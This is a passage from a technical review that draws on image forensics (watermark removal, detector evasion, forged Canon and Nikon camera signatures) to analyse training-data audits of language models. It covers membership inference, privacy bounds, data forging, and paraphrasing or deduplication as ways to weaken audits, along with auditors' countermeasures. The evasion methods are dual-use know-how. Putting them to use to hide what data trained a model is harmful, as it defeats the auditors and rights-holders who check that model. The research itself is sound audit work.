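The noise-and-reconstruction method works on the principle that Zhao and colleagues describe, but at the strength used here it removed almost nothing. The watermarks were a newer kind that the method's designers hadn't had in mind, so a proof that watermarks can be removed doesn't mean that a given tool will remove them.

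Goonatilake and Ateniese trained each network on output from the method it was meant to detect, so their detection rates don't show how well it would recognise a new method. Ordinary processing such as JPEG recompression also helps the forger. After recompression, the network trained on direct pixel changes detected 70% of the treated pictures instead of nearly all. In another test, an attacker who adjusted the pictures to evade one of these networks succeeded 99.97% of the time, but a newly trained network separated the adjusted pictures from clean ones perfectly.

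In theory, a forger could escape every such network. Goonatilake and Ateniese show that a remover would leave nothing to find if it kept a picture's content and redrew the fine detail exactly as it would vary in clean pictures. This meets Böhme and Kirchner's definition of a perfect attack, and none of the six methods came close to it.

### Signatures made in the camera

Signed capture is meant to prove that a photograph is genuine. The camera holds a secret key and uses it to compute a code from the picture file. If any part of the file changes, the code no longer matches, and nobody should be able to compute a new one without the key.

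Canon sold a system for signing photographs that might serve as evidence, and the Associated Press used it. In November 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted the secret keys from Canon cameras and used them to sign manipulated pictures, which Canon's own verification kit accepted as genuine (ElcomSoft, 2010). Boing Boing's *Dmitry Sklyarov and co. crack Canon's "image verification" anti-photoshopping tool* (2010) describes some of these pictures, including one of astronauts planting a Soviet flag on the moon. The camera kept the key in its working memory in readable form. Computerworld reported that Dmitry Sklyarov, the ElcomSoft analyst who found the flaw, considered it impossible to fix.

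In 2011 ElcomSoft also attacked Nikon's system for signing photographs. The camera protected its signing key poorly, and ElcomSoft said in a statement quoted by Nikon Rumors that its researchers had extracted the key and made hoax pictures that passed Nikon's verification software.

Nikon tried again in August 2025, when it added signing to its Z6 III camera using C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a picture's origin and history. Within days a photographer named Adam Horshack found a way to make the camera sign pictures it had not taken. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that the camera could combine a new exposure with an earlier raw file, and did not check that the earlier file was authentic before signing the result. Horshack later had it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the generated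 one, not a photograph of a screen, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Nikon suspended the service in early September, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates, the credentials that let others verify a camera's signatures. A software fix would not have been enough either, because pictures already signed through the flaw would keep passing verification until Nikon revoked the certificates behind them, as Horshack pointed out in remarks published in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Nikon then announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong.

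None of these attacks broke the mathematics of the signature. Canon's and Nikon's early cameras failed to protect their keys. In the 2025 case, the key stayed secret, but the camera's firmware accepted an input it should have rejected, so the camera put a valid signature on a false picture. A valid signature shows that someone used the key on a particular file. Whether that file is a photograph depends on everything the camera did before signing. Likewise, if hardware signs statements about a training run, whether those statements can be trusted depends on everything the hardware did before signing.

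### What a forger needs and what shows afterwards

A forger can fool a learned detector while knowing very little about it. They can practise on published detectors, ideally of several designs, without seeing the one an investigator uses. A forger who doesn't care which fake gets through may not need to practise at all. Carlini and Farid calculate that if a website's detector catches 90% of fakes, a forger who keeps uploading different ones will need ten uploads on average to get one through.

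Attackers can remove a watermark without the secret key, but *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* concludes from recent benchmarks, including the 2024 contest, that they do so more effectively when they know which scheme made it. The attacks on signed photographs took more skill. ElcomSoft had to analyse the cameras' hardware, and Horshack had to write data in Nikon's proprietary file format. But a forger who has extracted a key can sign any number of fakes without further research.

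Attacks on unseen detectors reduce picture quality the most. Carlini and Farid needed only invisible changes, but Eddoubi and colleagues don't describe theirs as imperceptible. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, their attacked pictures averaged 0.85 when they allowed changes of up to 8 levels, 0.63 at 16 levels and 0.47 at 32. The stronger attacks also transferred best. For attacks on watermarks, the loss of quality varies by method, as the table shows. Forging a signature doesn't have to reduce quality at all, since the signed fake can be identical to the original fake.

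In Eddoubi and colleagues' tests, saving attacked pictures as JPEGs reduced the damage to CLIP-based detectors by between a quarter and a half, so a website that recompresses uploads may weaken an attack by accident. But recompression also makes traces of watermark removal harder to find.

A signature made with a stolen key is the hardest forgery to notice because it is identical to one the camera would have made. The public learned of these failures because the people who found them announced them. An independent check, such as a watermark, can help. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that invisible watermarks usually survive ordinary editing, so a picture's watermark can contradict its signed record. If the generator behind Horshack's pug had watermarked its output, checking for the watermark might have exposed the picture despite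 its valid signature.

Carlini and Farid note that a forger who can study a detector before acting has the advantage, because the forger needs only one attack to succeed, while the defender has to stop them all. Over months or years the advantage moves to the defender, who can learn the forger's methods and re-examine old pictures. Such late detection does little good on social media, where most people see a post within minutes or hours, but it is more useful to a fact-checker going through an archive of news photographs.

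## What carries over from images to models, and the theoretical limits on audits

Böhme and Kirchner distinguished integrated attacks, which never leave the usual traces, from post-processing attacks, which remove them afterwards. This distinction also fits the methods of model developers. Removing repeated copies, training on paraphrases, adding noise to the updates and distilling from another model resemble integrated attacks, because the usual signal never forms or forms only weakly. Unlearning and output filters resemble post-processing attacks, because the developer tries to weaken or hide the signs of the text after the model has learned from it.

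This distinction affects what an auditor should ask for. Access to the weights lets an auditor bypass an output filter, but it helps much less when the developer trained on paraphrases, because the auditor can't recover a signal that training never produced.

An image investigator can examine every pixel of the finished file, whereas a model auditor may see only answers from a service that the developer runs and can change from day to day. The developer also controls far more of the process than most image forgers, who have to start with a camera's output.

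Some differences favour the auditor. Böhme and Kirchner doubted that an investigator with only a couple of pictures could use a small shift in correlation scores, but an auditor with a publisher's archive can look for a small shift across thousands of passages. A court may also order the developer to hand over training records.

A forger's doctored picture must still show the false scene, and a developer's model must still be worth paying for, so both are limited in what they can change to avoid detection. A developer would have to give up more than a forger for perfect concealment, because the model would have to behave exactly as it would have without the disputed data, and would then gain nothing from that data. A developer will presumably settle for less and try to keep the general skill while removing the signs that point to particular texts.

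The most troublesome difference between testing images and auditing models is in how error rates are measured. An investigator can measure how often a test wrongly flags genuine pictures by running it on a few hundred of them. To do the same for an audit, the investigator would need a few hundred models like the disputed one, all trained without the disputed data.

### Four predictions from the image record

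If developers resist audits as counterfeiters resisted image tests, four things should follow.

1. Tests of a single trace will fail once a developer targets that trace. A little added noise defeated the test for gaps in a brightness histogram. Paraphrasing should do the same to a test that looks only for low loss on exact wording.

2. Concealment will often leave traces of its own, as hiding JPEG compression and removing watermarks did. A developer who overdoes the unlearning of a book might release a model that finds the book less predictable than a model that never trained on it would. Such traces will often prove less than they do in images, because deduplication, distillation and filtering are also ordinary engineering.

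3. Secret or randomised tests will last longer than fixed, published ones. Böhme and Kirchner thought the advantages of a secret method would be temporary and highly uncertain, but Chen and colleagues' secret random choice of statistics did make attacks fail more often. An auditor could likewise draw new test items for each case, though each draw may work only once, because the questions arrive on the developer's own servers.

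4. Signed records will shift the attack to keys and inputs, as happened with Canon's and Nikon's cameras. Böhme and Kirchner also described a simpler way to supply a false input, which is to display or print a doctored picture and photograph it again. A developer could similarly rewrite a book before the signed part of training begins, and the record would then be accurate about the rewritten text.

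These are extrapolations from a different field. Theory can say more about which audits could work at all, and under what assumptions.

### The audit as a test between two hypotheses

Statisticians would treat an audit as a choice between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the developer trained the model without the disputed data, and the alternative, H₁, is that the developer trained it with the data. The auditor computes a number from the model, such as its loss on a text, and accuses the developer if it falls in a range fixed in advance. The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of an accusation when H₀ is true, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the probability when H₁ is true.

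If the auditor knew the probability of every observation under each hypothesis, the best rule would be to divide the probability under H₁ by the probability under H₀ and accuse the developer when the ratio exceeds a threshold. A developer who wants to evade the audit tries to make the two probabilities similar, so that the ratio stays near 1.

Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, analyse this kind of contest as a game, building on their earlier source identification game for image forensics. A defender receives a sequence of symbols and must decide whether it came from a source X. An attacker takes a sequence from another source, Y, and alters it so that the defender will attribute it to X. The attacker may change the sequence only up to a set limit, and the defender must keep the false positive rate below a set level. The defender tries to minimise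 the probability that an altered sequence passes, while the attacker tries to maximise it.

In an audit, X would correspond to models trained without the disputed data and Y to models trained with it. The limit on changes would correspond to how much usefulness the developer is willing to give up.

Barni and Tondi solve the game for long sequences and a defender who looks only at how often each symbol occurs. If each player discards every strategy that does worse than another whatever the opponent does, and repeats this in the smaller game that remains, only one pair of strategies survives. Neither player gains by departing from it, so the cycle of attack and countermeasure ends, at least under these rules. The solution also defines an indistinguishability region, which is the set of sources an attacker can disguise well enough that the defender's chance of missing them does not approach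 zero as the sequence grows.

Suppose X produces zeros and ones equally often, while 60% of Y's symbols are ones, and an attacker wants to pass Y's output off as X's. An attacker who may change 10% of the symbols can turn 6,000 ones in 10,000 into 5,000, and counting ones will then never reveal the source. An attacker who may change only 5% can get no lower than 5,500, which is 500 more than expected from X. Chance typically moves the count by about 50 in 10,000 symbols from X, so this excess is ten times the usual deviation. In 100 symbols, the same attacker would leave 55 ones, which X could easily produce by chance. Pooling more evidence therefore helps the defender only when the attacker can't change enough symbols to close the gap completely.

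*Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least change, to work out which sources a defender can tell apart. In the example, turning one source into the other requires changing one symbol in ten.

The attacker does better when both players know X only from samples. Auditors are in that position because they have to estimate how an innocent model behaves. The indistinguishability region is the same whether the players share one sample or each have their own, so in this game, keeping the reference sample secret doesn't help the defender tell more sources apart in the long run. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who kept secret which statistics the detector used, whereas the game fixes the statistics in advance.

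In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (2017), the attacker can also tamper with the samples the defender uses to learn about X. An auditor who accepts comparison text or a comparison model from the developer runs the same risk.

The game doesn't yield numbers for a real audit. It assumes that each symbol is independent of the others, which is not true of passages in a book. It also requires a single measure of the size of the attacker's changes, and there is no agreed measure of how much usefulness a developer would sacrifice to pass an audit.

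### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy puts a numerical limit on how well any audit can work, including audits that nobody has invented yet. Image counterfeiters never had a comparable guarantee against unknown tests.

A training procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if it satisfies the following condition for any two datasets D₀ and D₁ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible models:

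Pr[train(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[train(D₀) ∈ S] + δ.

The parameter ε controls how much one record can change the probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers achieve this by adding random noise during training. Now let D₁ contain the disputed record and D₀ omit it, and let S be all the models that would lead the auditor to accuse the developer. The probability on the left is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so

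TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

With ε = 1, an FPR of 1% and a negligible δ, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Flagging 1% of records at random would catch 1% of the training records. Access to the weights doesn't raise the limit, because the condition covers anything the auditor could compute from the model.

Researchers also use the inequality in reverse to check whether a system is as private as its developer believes. If a membership test catches 20% of used records at an FPR of 1%, and δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, express privacy on a different scale by comparing the auditor's task to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. The same calculation limits the detection of invisible watermarks under noise, so a μ of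 1 again allows a TPR of about 9% at an FPR of 1%.

The guarantee in the inequality covers only one record, but a publisher's archive might supply k of them. Adding the records to the dataset one at a time applies the condition k times, and each step multiplies the probability by up to e^ε. The result is

TPR ≤ e^(kε) · FPR + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

If ε is 1, the FPR is 1% and δ is negligible, the upper bound on the TPR rises from 2.7% for one record to 7.4% for two, 20% for three and 55% for four. With five records the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the TPR. The bound therefore constrains dataset inference much less than a test of a single record.

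The inequality only sets a ceiling on the TPR, so a pooled audit's actual TPR may be far lower, even though the developer's guarantee is weaker. The developer could also keep the original 2.7% ceiling for a whole archive of 1,000 records by aiming for ε = 0.001 per record, but that would take far more noise.

How much a privacy bound limits an audit depends on what the developer counts as a record. If each paragraph is a record, a book with 3,000 paragraphs counts as 3,000 records, and repeated copies add more. If everything from one publisher is a single record, the bound for one record covers the publisher's entire archive. An auditor can therefore infer little about a copyright audit from a claim that a model has ε = 1 unless the developer also states what counts as a record.

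### Why ordinary membership inference cannot prove training

The FPR in these inequalities is a probability over training runs that left the data out. Anyone who wants to use a membership test as proof has to show that this probability is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders can't do this for a large commercial model because they can't retrain it without the data.

The usual shortcut for estimating a test's false positive rate (FPR) is to run the test on other texts that the developer certainly didn't use. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail even when the test and the other texts have no flaws. Suppose that a model not trained on a particular article has a loss on it of 0 after half of training runs and 1 after the other half, purely by chance. Every other unused article always has a loss of 1. An auditor who accuses the developer whenever the loss is below 0.5 would wrongly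 accuse half of innocent developers over this article. But the auditor has only one model, and running the test on the other articles produces no false alarms, so the measured FPR is zero.

Real comparison texts usually have more obvious faults. To reduce differences in date and subject, one group compared papers from the month before the training cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with papers from the month after. Simple classifiers could not tell the two sets apart. Zhang and colleagues object that the method works only for text published close to the cutoff, and that the developer may have stopped collecting papers from that source long before then. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its training data is newer than the official cutoff.

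Yang and colleagues try to correct for unsuitable comparison texts instead of avoiding them. They learn how test scores vary with the content of unused items, then predict how unused items would score if they resembled the training data. They also measure how inaccurate such predictions become when the two kinds of content differ, and lower their estimate of the privacy leak accordingly. In their experiments on images and text, uncorrected audits could greatly overstate the leak, and the correction made the estimates more stable. However, the auditor must start with items known to have been in the training set, and a publisher is trying to prove that its items were. The method is therefore more useful for measuring a model's privacy than for accusing its developer.

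The kinds of evidence that Zhang and colleagues accept don't require training new models. If the data owner plants a randomly chosen mark, the false positive rate depends only on that random choice, provided the mark doesn't influence anything else the model trains on. Watermarked text works similarly, with a random key that makes some words slightly more likely than others.

They argue for using verbatim passages as evidence by counting the alternatives. If an auditor tries P prompts and there are U plausible continuations, all about equally likely, the chance that a model not trained on the text produces it exactly is at most roughly P/U. With 100 prompts and a trillion continuations, that is one in ten billion. Reproducing several sentences of a news report from a short prompt is therefore evidence of training, because an enormous number of other continuations were possible, while continuing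 "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" proves nothing, because there are hardly any alternatives.

Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody can count U in practice. They rely on it being vastly larger than P for long and unpredictable passages, and note that extraction studies following this approach have reported no false positives. If a model recites a famous passage, that shows it trained on those words, but not necessarily on the data owner's copy, because other websites may have quoted them. The ability to summarise a book is much weaker evidence that a model trained on it. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do this from encyclopedia entries.

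The argument applies only to proof at a known error rate. A membership test can still give a publisher reason to investigate, and it is sound in laboratory studies where researchers control the training data. Developers can exploit the gap between suspicion and proof without altering anything, by asking the accuser for the test's false-positive rate.

### Different data, same model

Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and Papernot show in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a training record can name the wrong data and still lead to the right model. So even a complete record, which would spare the auditor from inferring anything from the model's behaviour, does not settle which data the developer used.

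At each training step, the software takes a batch of items, calculates how the weights should change to lower the loss on each item, and applies the average of those changes. Different batches can produce the same step because they can have the same average. For example, changes of 1 and 3 average 2, and so do changes of 0 and 4. In what researchers call data forging, a developer who finds a substitute for every batch that contained a disputed item can present a training record that omits the item and ends at the same weights.

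Thudi and colleagues prove that large batches make forging easier. If the changes for single items have variance σ², the average over b items differs from the overall mean by more than t with probability at most σ²/(bt²). As b grows, nearly all batches from the same kind of data give nearly the same step. In an experiment on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they replaced batches containing a particular image with others. With batches of 1,000, the resulting weights differed from the originals by only about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that neither the final weights nor a log of intermediate ones can prove that an item was absent. A developer can credibly claim only to have followed a certain procedure, and outsiders must be able to check that it did. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers the same weakness from the perspective of a developer who wants to rebut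 a membership claim.

Critics replied that a model "about 10⁻⁶ away" is not the same model. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which describes a system for proving that a developer has unlearned data, distinguishes exact forgery, which leaves no difference, from approximate forgery, which leaves a small one. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which exact forgery of a training step is provably impossible. The conditions are quick to check, and every saved model in the experiments met them. Baluta (2023), in *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, lists 55 such models from three small image networks. Baluta also found that differences as small as 10⁻¹⁴ grew into visibly different models over five passes through the data. In a talk about this work, Baluta presented the check as a way for courts to resolve disputes over training data beyond reasonable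 doubt.

An auditor cannot always insist that a developer's training record reproduce exactly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and graphics processors order additions partly for speed. Even an honest developer's record may therefore fail to match exactly. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman and colleagues eliminated the error by using the original hardware and software with fixed settings. An auditor without that hardware has to tolerate some error.

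Suliman and colleagues then compared the honest error with the error from known forging methods. An informed auditor would easily catch a forger who had to replace every item in a batch. The forging error in that case was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in the two more precise number formats tested, and about 100 times as large in bfloat16, a less precise format that speeds up training.

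Replacing a single item was less conspicuous. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error and sometimes ten times as large. In other settings it was about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. Forging worked best on items the model had already learned well, because those items barely affect the average. It worked worse early in training. A forger also has to replace the item every time it appears.

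The auditor also has to choose the tolerance well. For the digit network, repeating a step on the same graphics card gave an error of around 10⁻⁸. When Suliman and colleagues fixed the order of operations but switched to a different card, the error rose to about 10⁻⁶. A tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would therefore reject an honest record from the other card, but raising it to 10⁻⁶ would allow errors as large as those in Thudi and colleagues' forgeries.

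Better forging methods might appear, so several researchers have asked whether good substitutes exist. Suliman and colleagues find that there may be infinitely many substitutes if items can take any numerical value. Finding one that is also a valid item, such as an image with pixel values between 0 and 255, is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show that substitutes are rare. For a tolerance t, the volume of suitable data points is at most on the order of t^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of values in a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. For linear regression r is 2, so with 102 values per point the exponent is 50, and making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the bound by a factor of 10⁵⁰. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which an auditor could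 in principle detect by comparing it with ordinary data. However, the theorem assumes continuous data, and text is made of discrete tokens.

This evidence makes wholesale forging look impractical for now, but it is less certain that forging is impractical for a few disputed items in a very large model. The largest network that Suliman and colleagues tested had under six million weights, and developers of large language models commonly use both big batches and bfloat16, the conditions in which replacing one item was hardest to notice. However, the forger chooses the substitutes after training, so requiring the developer to publish a commitment to each batch beforehand would prevent the swap.

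## Experiments on deduplicated and paraphrased training data

Only experiments can show how much a developer can weaken an audit without degrading the model's performance. The simplest techniques, deduplication and paraphrasing, change the text before training starts and require access only to the data.

### Removing repeated copies

Repetition is the main reason a language model memorises a passage. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) measured this effect in *Mosaic Memory* with 200 machine-written passages of 100 tokens each. They inserted half of the passages into public-domain books and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They then ran a ratio test on all 200 passages, dividing the model's loss on each passage by the loss of a second model that never trained on it, to correct for how predictable the passage is. The test's AUC for distinguishing inserted passages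 from the others was 0.59 when each inserted passage appeared once and 0.90 when each appeared ten times.

Developers remove duplicates mostly for reasons other than defeating audits. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, an early and influential study, found clear advantages to the practice and observed no disadvantages. Its best-known method deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that also occurs elsewhere in the data. Many developers, including GPT-3's, have also removed whole documents that nearly match another. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, cutting ten copies of a passage to one would have removed most of the auditor's signal.

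### What survives deduplication

Matching exact runs of text misses copies that differ slightly. Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with one exact copy of each passage and nine altered ones. Replacing four of the 100 tokens in each altered copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. Replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still well above the 0.59 for a single copy.

In a later study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), they turned this into an exchange rate between near-duplicates and exact copies:

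ρ = (number of exact copies that would give the same AUC) / (number of near-duplicates).

If ten near-duplicates raise the AUC as much as six exact copies would, ρ is 0.6. Across four small models from different developers, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 when a tenth of the tokens differed, and between 0.13 and 0.19 when half did. Inserting ten random tokens after every 20 tokens of the passage had surprisingly little effect, leaving ρ at 0.70.

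Near-duplicates are also common. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training collection whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 versions within about 10% of the original wording, and more than 20,000 within about 50%. At a ρ of 0.6, the 3,000 close versions would have the effect of 1,800 exact copies, so deleting every exact duplicate could leave more than half of the memorisation in place. This estimate is rough because ρ was measured on small models and may not hold for thousands of copies.

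A developer could filter more aggressively, but *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that this could remove valuable training data and make the model worse. The versions that survive filtering help an auditor with text that has spread in many forms, such as agency news reports or much-quoted books, but not with an article that appeared only once, behind a paywall.

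Shilov and colleagues found that shared words mattered far more than shared meaning. Altered copies that kept the meaning were only slightly more effective than copies that didn't, and paraphrases seemed to work mainly through the words they shared with the original. This may be less true of larger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

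### Reciting a text after its removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the passages where it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did this for about 152,000 passages. They then deleted every exact occurrence of the recorded passages from the training data, trained new models from scratch on what remained, and repeated the test. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

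Near-duplicates mostly explained this. Liu and colleagues looked up a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete, and for every one they found a close variant that exact matching had missed. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new models completed only about 1% of the passages. These were mainly patterns that a model can continue without memorising them, such as counting in Roman numerals.

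A developer who deleted every exact copy of a publisher's text could therefore still release a model that reproduces it. The publisher's evidence and the developer's denial could both be accurate, so a developer who claims to have excluded a text has to specify what counts as the same text. "We removed all exact copies" is a much weaker claim than "we removed everything that shares five consecutive tokens with the text".

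### How strong the tests are without evasion

Text that appears only once in pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text, leaves little signal for evasion to remove. Even without evasion, the plain loss test barely beat guessing, and the much stronger test that Hayes and colleagues ran stayed below an AUC of 0.7. An earlier version of their study, *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), describes the stronger test. They trained each comparison model on a random half of a fixed pool of web texts, so about half of the models had trained on any given text. The auditor checks whether the disputed model's loss on a text more closely resembles the losses of the models that trained on it or those of the models that did not. Their models had between 10 million and one billion parameters.

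Fine-tuning leaves much clearer traces of its data than pretraining does. The dataset is small, training often repeats it several times, and no later training weakens the traces. Experiments on paraphrasing have therefore concentrated on fine-tuned models, where the traces are clear enough to test whether paraphrasing hides them.

### Training on paraphrases

Ertan and colleagues framed their experiment as a trial. The prosecutor submits a text and may query the model. The accused developer may have rewritten its training data in any way that keeps the meaning. The judge never sees that data and has to set a score above which a text counts as used in training. They call a test robust if a text and a faithful paraphrase get nearly the same score from the same model. Rewriting would not help the developer evade such a test, because the original would score about as high as the version used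 in training.

To see whether existing tests meet this standard, Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, in three passes over text from arXiv, PubMed, Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages. Some models trained on the original text, some on paraphrases written by language models, and some on paraphrases without names, numbers and dates. They then ran nine tests using the original wording. One was a control that counted words and never queried the model. Its AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, so the used and unused texts did not differ in any obvious way.

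The table gives the range across the five sources. The averages cover the eight tests that queried the model. Light fine-tuning (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model fixed, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

| Fine-tuning | Training text | Average AUC | Average TPR at 1% FPR | TPR of the ratio test at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Original | 0.66–0.69 | 4–6% | 12–20% |
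| Light | Paraphrased | 0.56–0.60 | 2–3% | 3–8% |
| Light | Paraphrased, facts removed | 0.52–0.55 | 1–2% | 1–6% |
| Full | Original | 0.96–0.97 | 95% | 100% |
| Full | Paraphrased | 0.79–0.86 | 18–43% | 75–97% |
| Full | Paraphrased, facts removed | 0.63–0.73 | 4–15% | 18–60% |

The weight of one positive result is the TPR divided by the FPR, or how many times more likely the test is to flag a used text than an unused one. For arXiv text after light fine-tuning, the average TPR at 1% FPR fell from 6% to 3% with paraphrasing and to 1% when the facts were removed, so the weight fell from 6 to 3 to 1. If a judge initially thinks it equally likely that the developer did or did not use the text, a flag should raise the judge's probability of use to 86% if the developer trained on the original and to 75% if it trained on a paraphrase. If the facts were removed, the probability stays at 50%.

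A publisher with many passages has a better chance of detecting their use. Among 1,000 independent passages, a test with an FPR of 1% would flag about 10 if the developer had used none of them, and about 30 if it had trained on paraphrases of them all. The count for unused passages typically varies by about three, so 30 flags would be hard to attribute to chance. With the facts removed, the two expected counts are the same, so counting flags doesn't help. But an AUC of 0.55 means that the scores as a whole still differ slightly, and dataset inference might detect that difference. Ertan and colleagues treat dataset inference as a separate problem and did not test it.

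Paraphrasing protected the developer much less after full fine-tuning. The ratio test still flagged 75–97% of the used texts at an FPR of 1%, so one flag would have had a weight of at least 75. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge the remaining signal but doubt its value as evidence, because a judge has to fix a threshold and paraphrasing can shift the scores enough to make any threshold unstable. This objection seems too strong, because an auditor with suitable unused texts can set the threshold from those texts' scores on the disputed model, without considering how the used texts were worded. The main obstacle is finding suitable unused texts, which is just as hard without paraphrasing.

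Removing facts without paraphrasing concealed little. After full fine-tuning, the average AUC was still 0.91–0.95, so most of the concealment came from the paraphrasing.

It is less clear how much rewriting the data hurts the model. Ertan and colleagues had three language models grade answers to 325 questions about each source, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the original text, 52.8 after training on paraphrases and 49.1 after training with the facts removed. They conclude that rewriting does not make the model less useful, and suggest that it may even help by discouraging the model from relying on exact phrases. But training on the original text added only 1.7 points, so a loss would have been hard to detect with these questions. On Hacker News text, the models trained without the facts averaged 39.3, down from 42.1 before fine-tuning.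 Removing the facts is also not an option for a developer who wants the model to know names, numbers and dates.

SOFT, an earlier defence that paraphrases only the most exposed training texts, appeared to reduce membership tests to chance level. Ertan and colleagues ran its published code and found that it discarded the fine-tuned weights and tested the original model, which had never trained on the disputed texts. The near-chance scores were therefore not evidence that the defence worked. With the errors corrected, SOFT hid less than paraphrasing every text did, even though it relies on access to the model's internals.

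All these results come from fine-tuning, where training data is easier to detect than in pretraining. A developer has little need to paraphrase text that appears only once in pretraining to defeat tests on single items, because those tests do little better than guessing even on the original wording. Paraphrasing would matter more in pretraining against methods that depend on exact wording but don't need a clear signal from every passage, such as the comparison of continuations in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*.

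### Searching for the rewritten version

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, report a steeper fall than Ertan and colleagues, and then try to reverse it. They fine-tuned Llama-2 either on Wikipedia articles or on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. The rewriting cut the AUC of the loss test on the original articles from 1.000 to 0.539. At an FPR of 5%, the share of used articles that the test caught fell from 100% to 4%.

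The fall was steep partly because the starting point was high. In the standard set-up, the model trains on the same 100 texts 30 times, far more repetition than most training data gets. A lyrical version of an encyclopedia article is also further from the original than an ordinary paraphrase.

Their countermeasure, Synthesis Data Reversion, assumes that the model has memorised something, but not the original wording. If the auditor can rewrite the disputed texts roughly as the developer did, the usual tests should work again. The auditor needs the disputed texts, comparison texts that the developer certainly did not use, token probabilities from the model, and a second language model to rewrite the texts.

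The search begins with a list of 23 broad styles, such as news report, recipe, interview and sermon. The second model rewrites a few opening sentences in each style, and the auditor measures how confidently the disputed model continues them. High confidence suggests that the training data included that style. The auditor keeps the five best styles, rewrites all the disputed and comparison texts in each, and runs a membership test on the results. The auditor then chooses the style that best separates the two groups.

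The auditor then refines the instruction for that style. The disputed model continues some of the rewritten openings. The second model compares these continuations with its own rewrites and suggests changes to the instruction, such as asking for more vivid imagery. The auditor keeps a change only if it separates the two groups better.

The next table shows the results of the loss test before and after the search for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. In the last three rows, the developer used styles not on the auditor's list.

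| Training text | AUC before | AUC after | TPR at 5% FPR before | TPR at 5% FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, listed styles | 0.637 | 0.766 | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| Wikipedia, unlisted styles | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Web pages, unlisted styles | 0.584 | 0.673 | 7.2% | 13.0% |
| Hacker News, unlisted styles | 0.542 | 0.627 | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The search raised the weight of a flag from 1.8 to 4.6 for Wikipedia text in unlisted styles, but only from 1.3 to 1.7 for Hacker News. Averaged over five tests, the AUC on Wikipedia text rose by as much as 0.20 for one listed style and not at all for another. On text rewritten by people rather than a language model, the search improved three of the four tests that Li and colleagues tried and made the fourth worse.

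The search often chose the wrong style but still worked. For articles rewritten as news reports, it chose a list of frequently asked questions, yet the average AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.904. An auditor could therefore argue that a developer had trained on some version of the articles, but could not use the search to establish how the developer had rewritten them.

### Does the search manufacture evidence?

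An auditor who tries many rewrites and reports the one that best separates used from unused texts raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose the developer never used the texts, and each rewrite has a 5% chance of appearing to show use. If the results were independent, at least one of five rewrites would appear to show use 23% of the time, and at least one of 20 would do so 64% of the time. Rewrites of the same texts tend to give similar results, so the actual false positive rate would be lower, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

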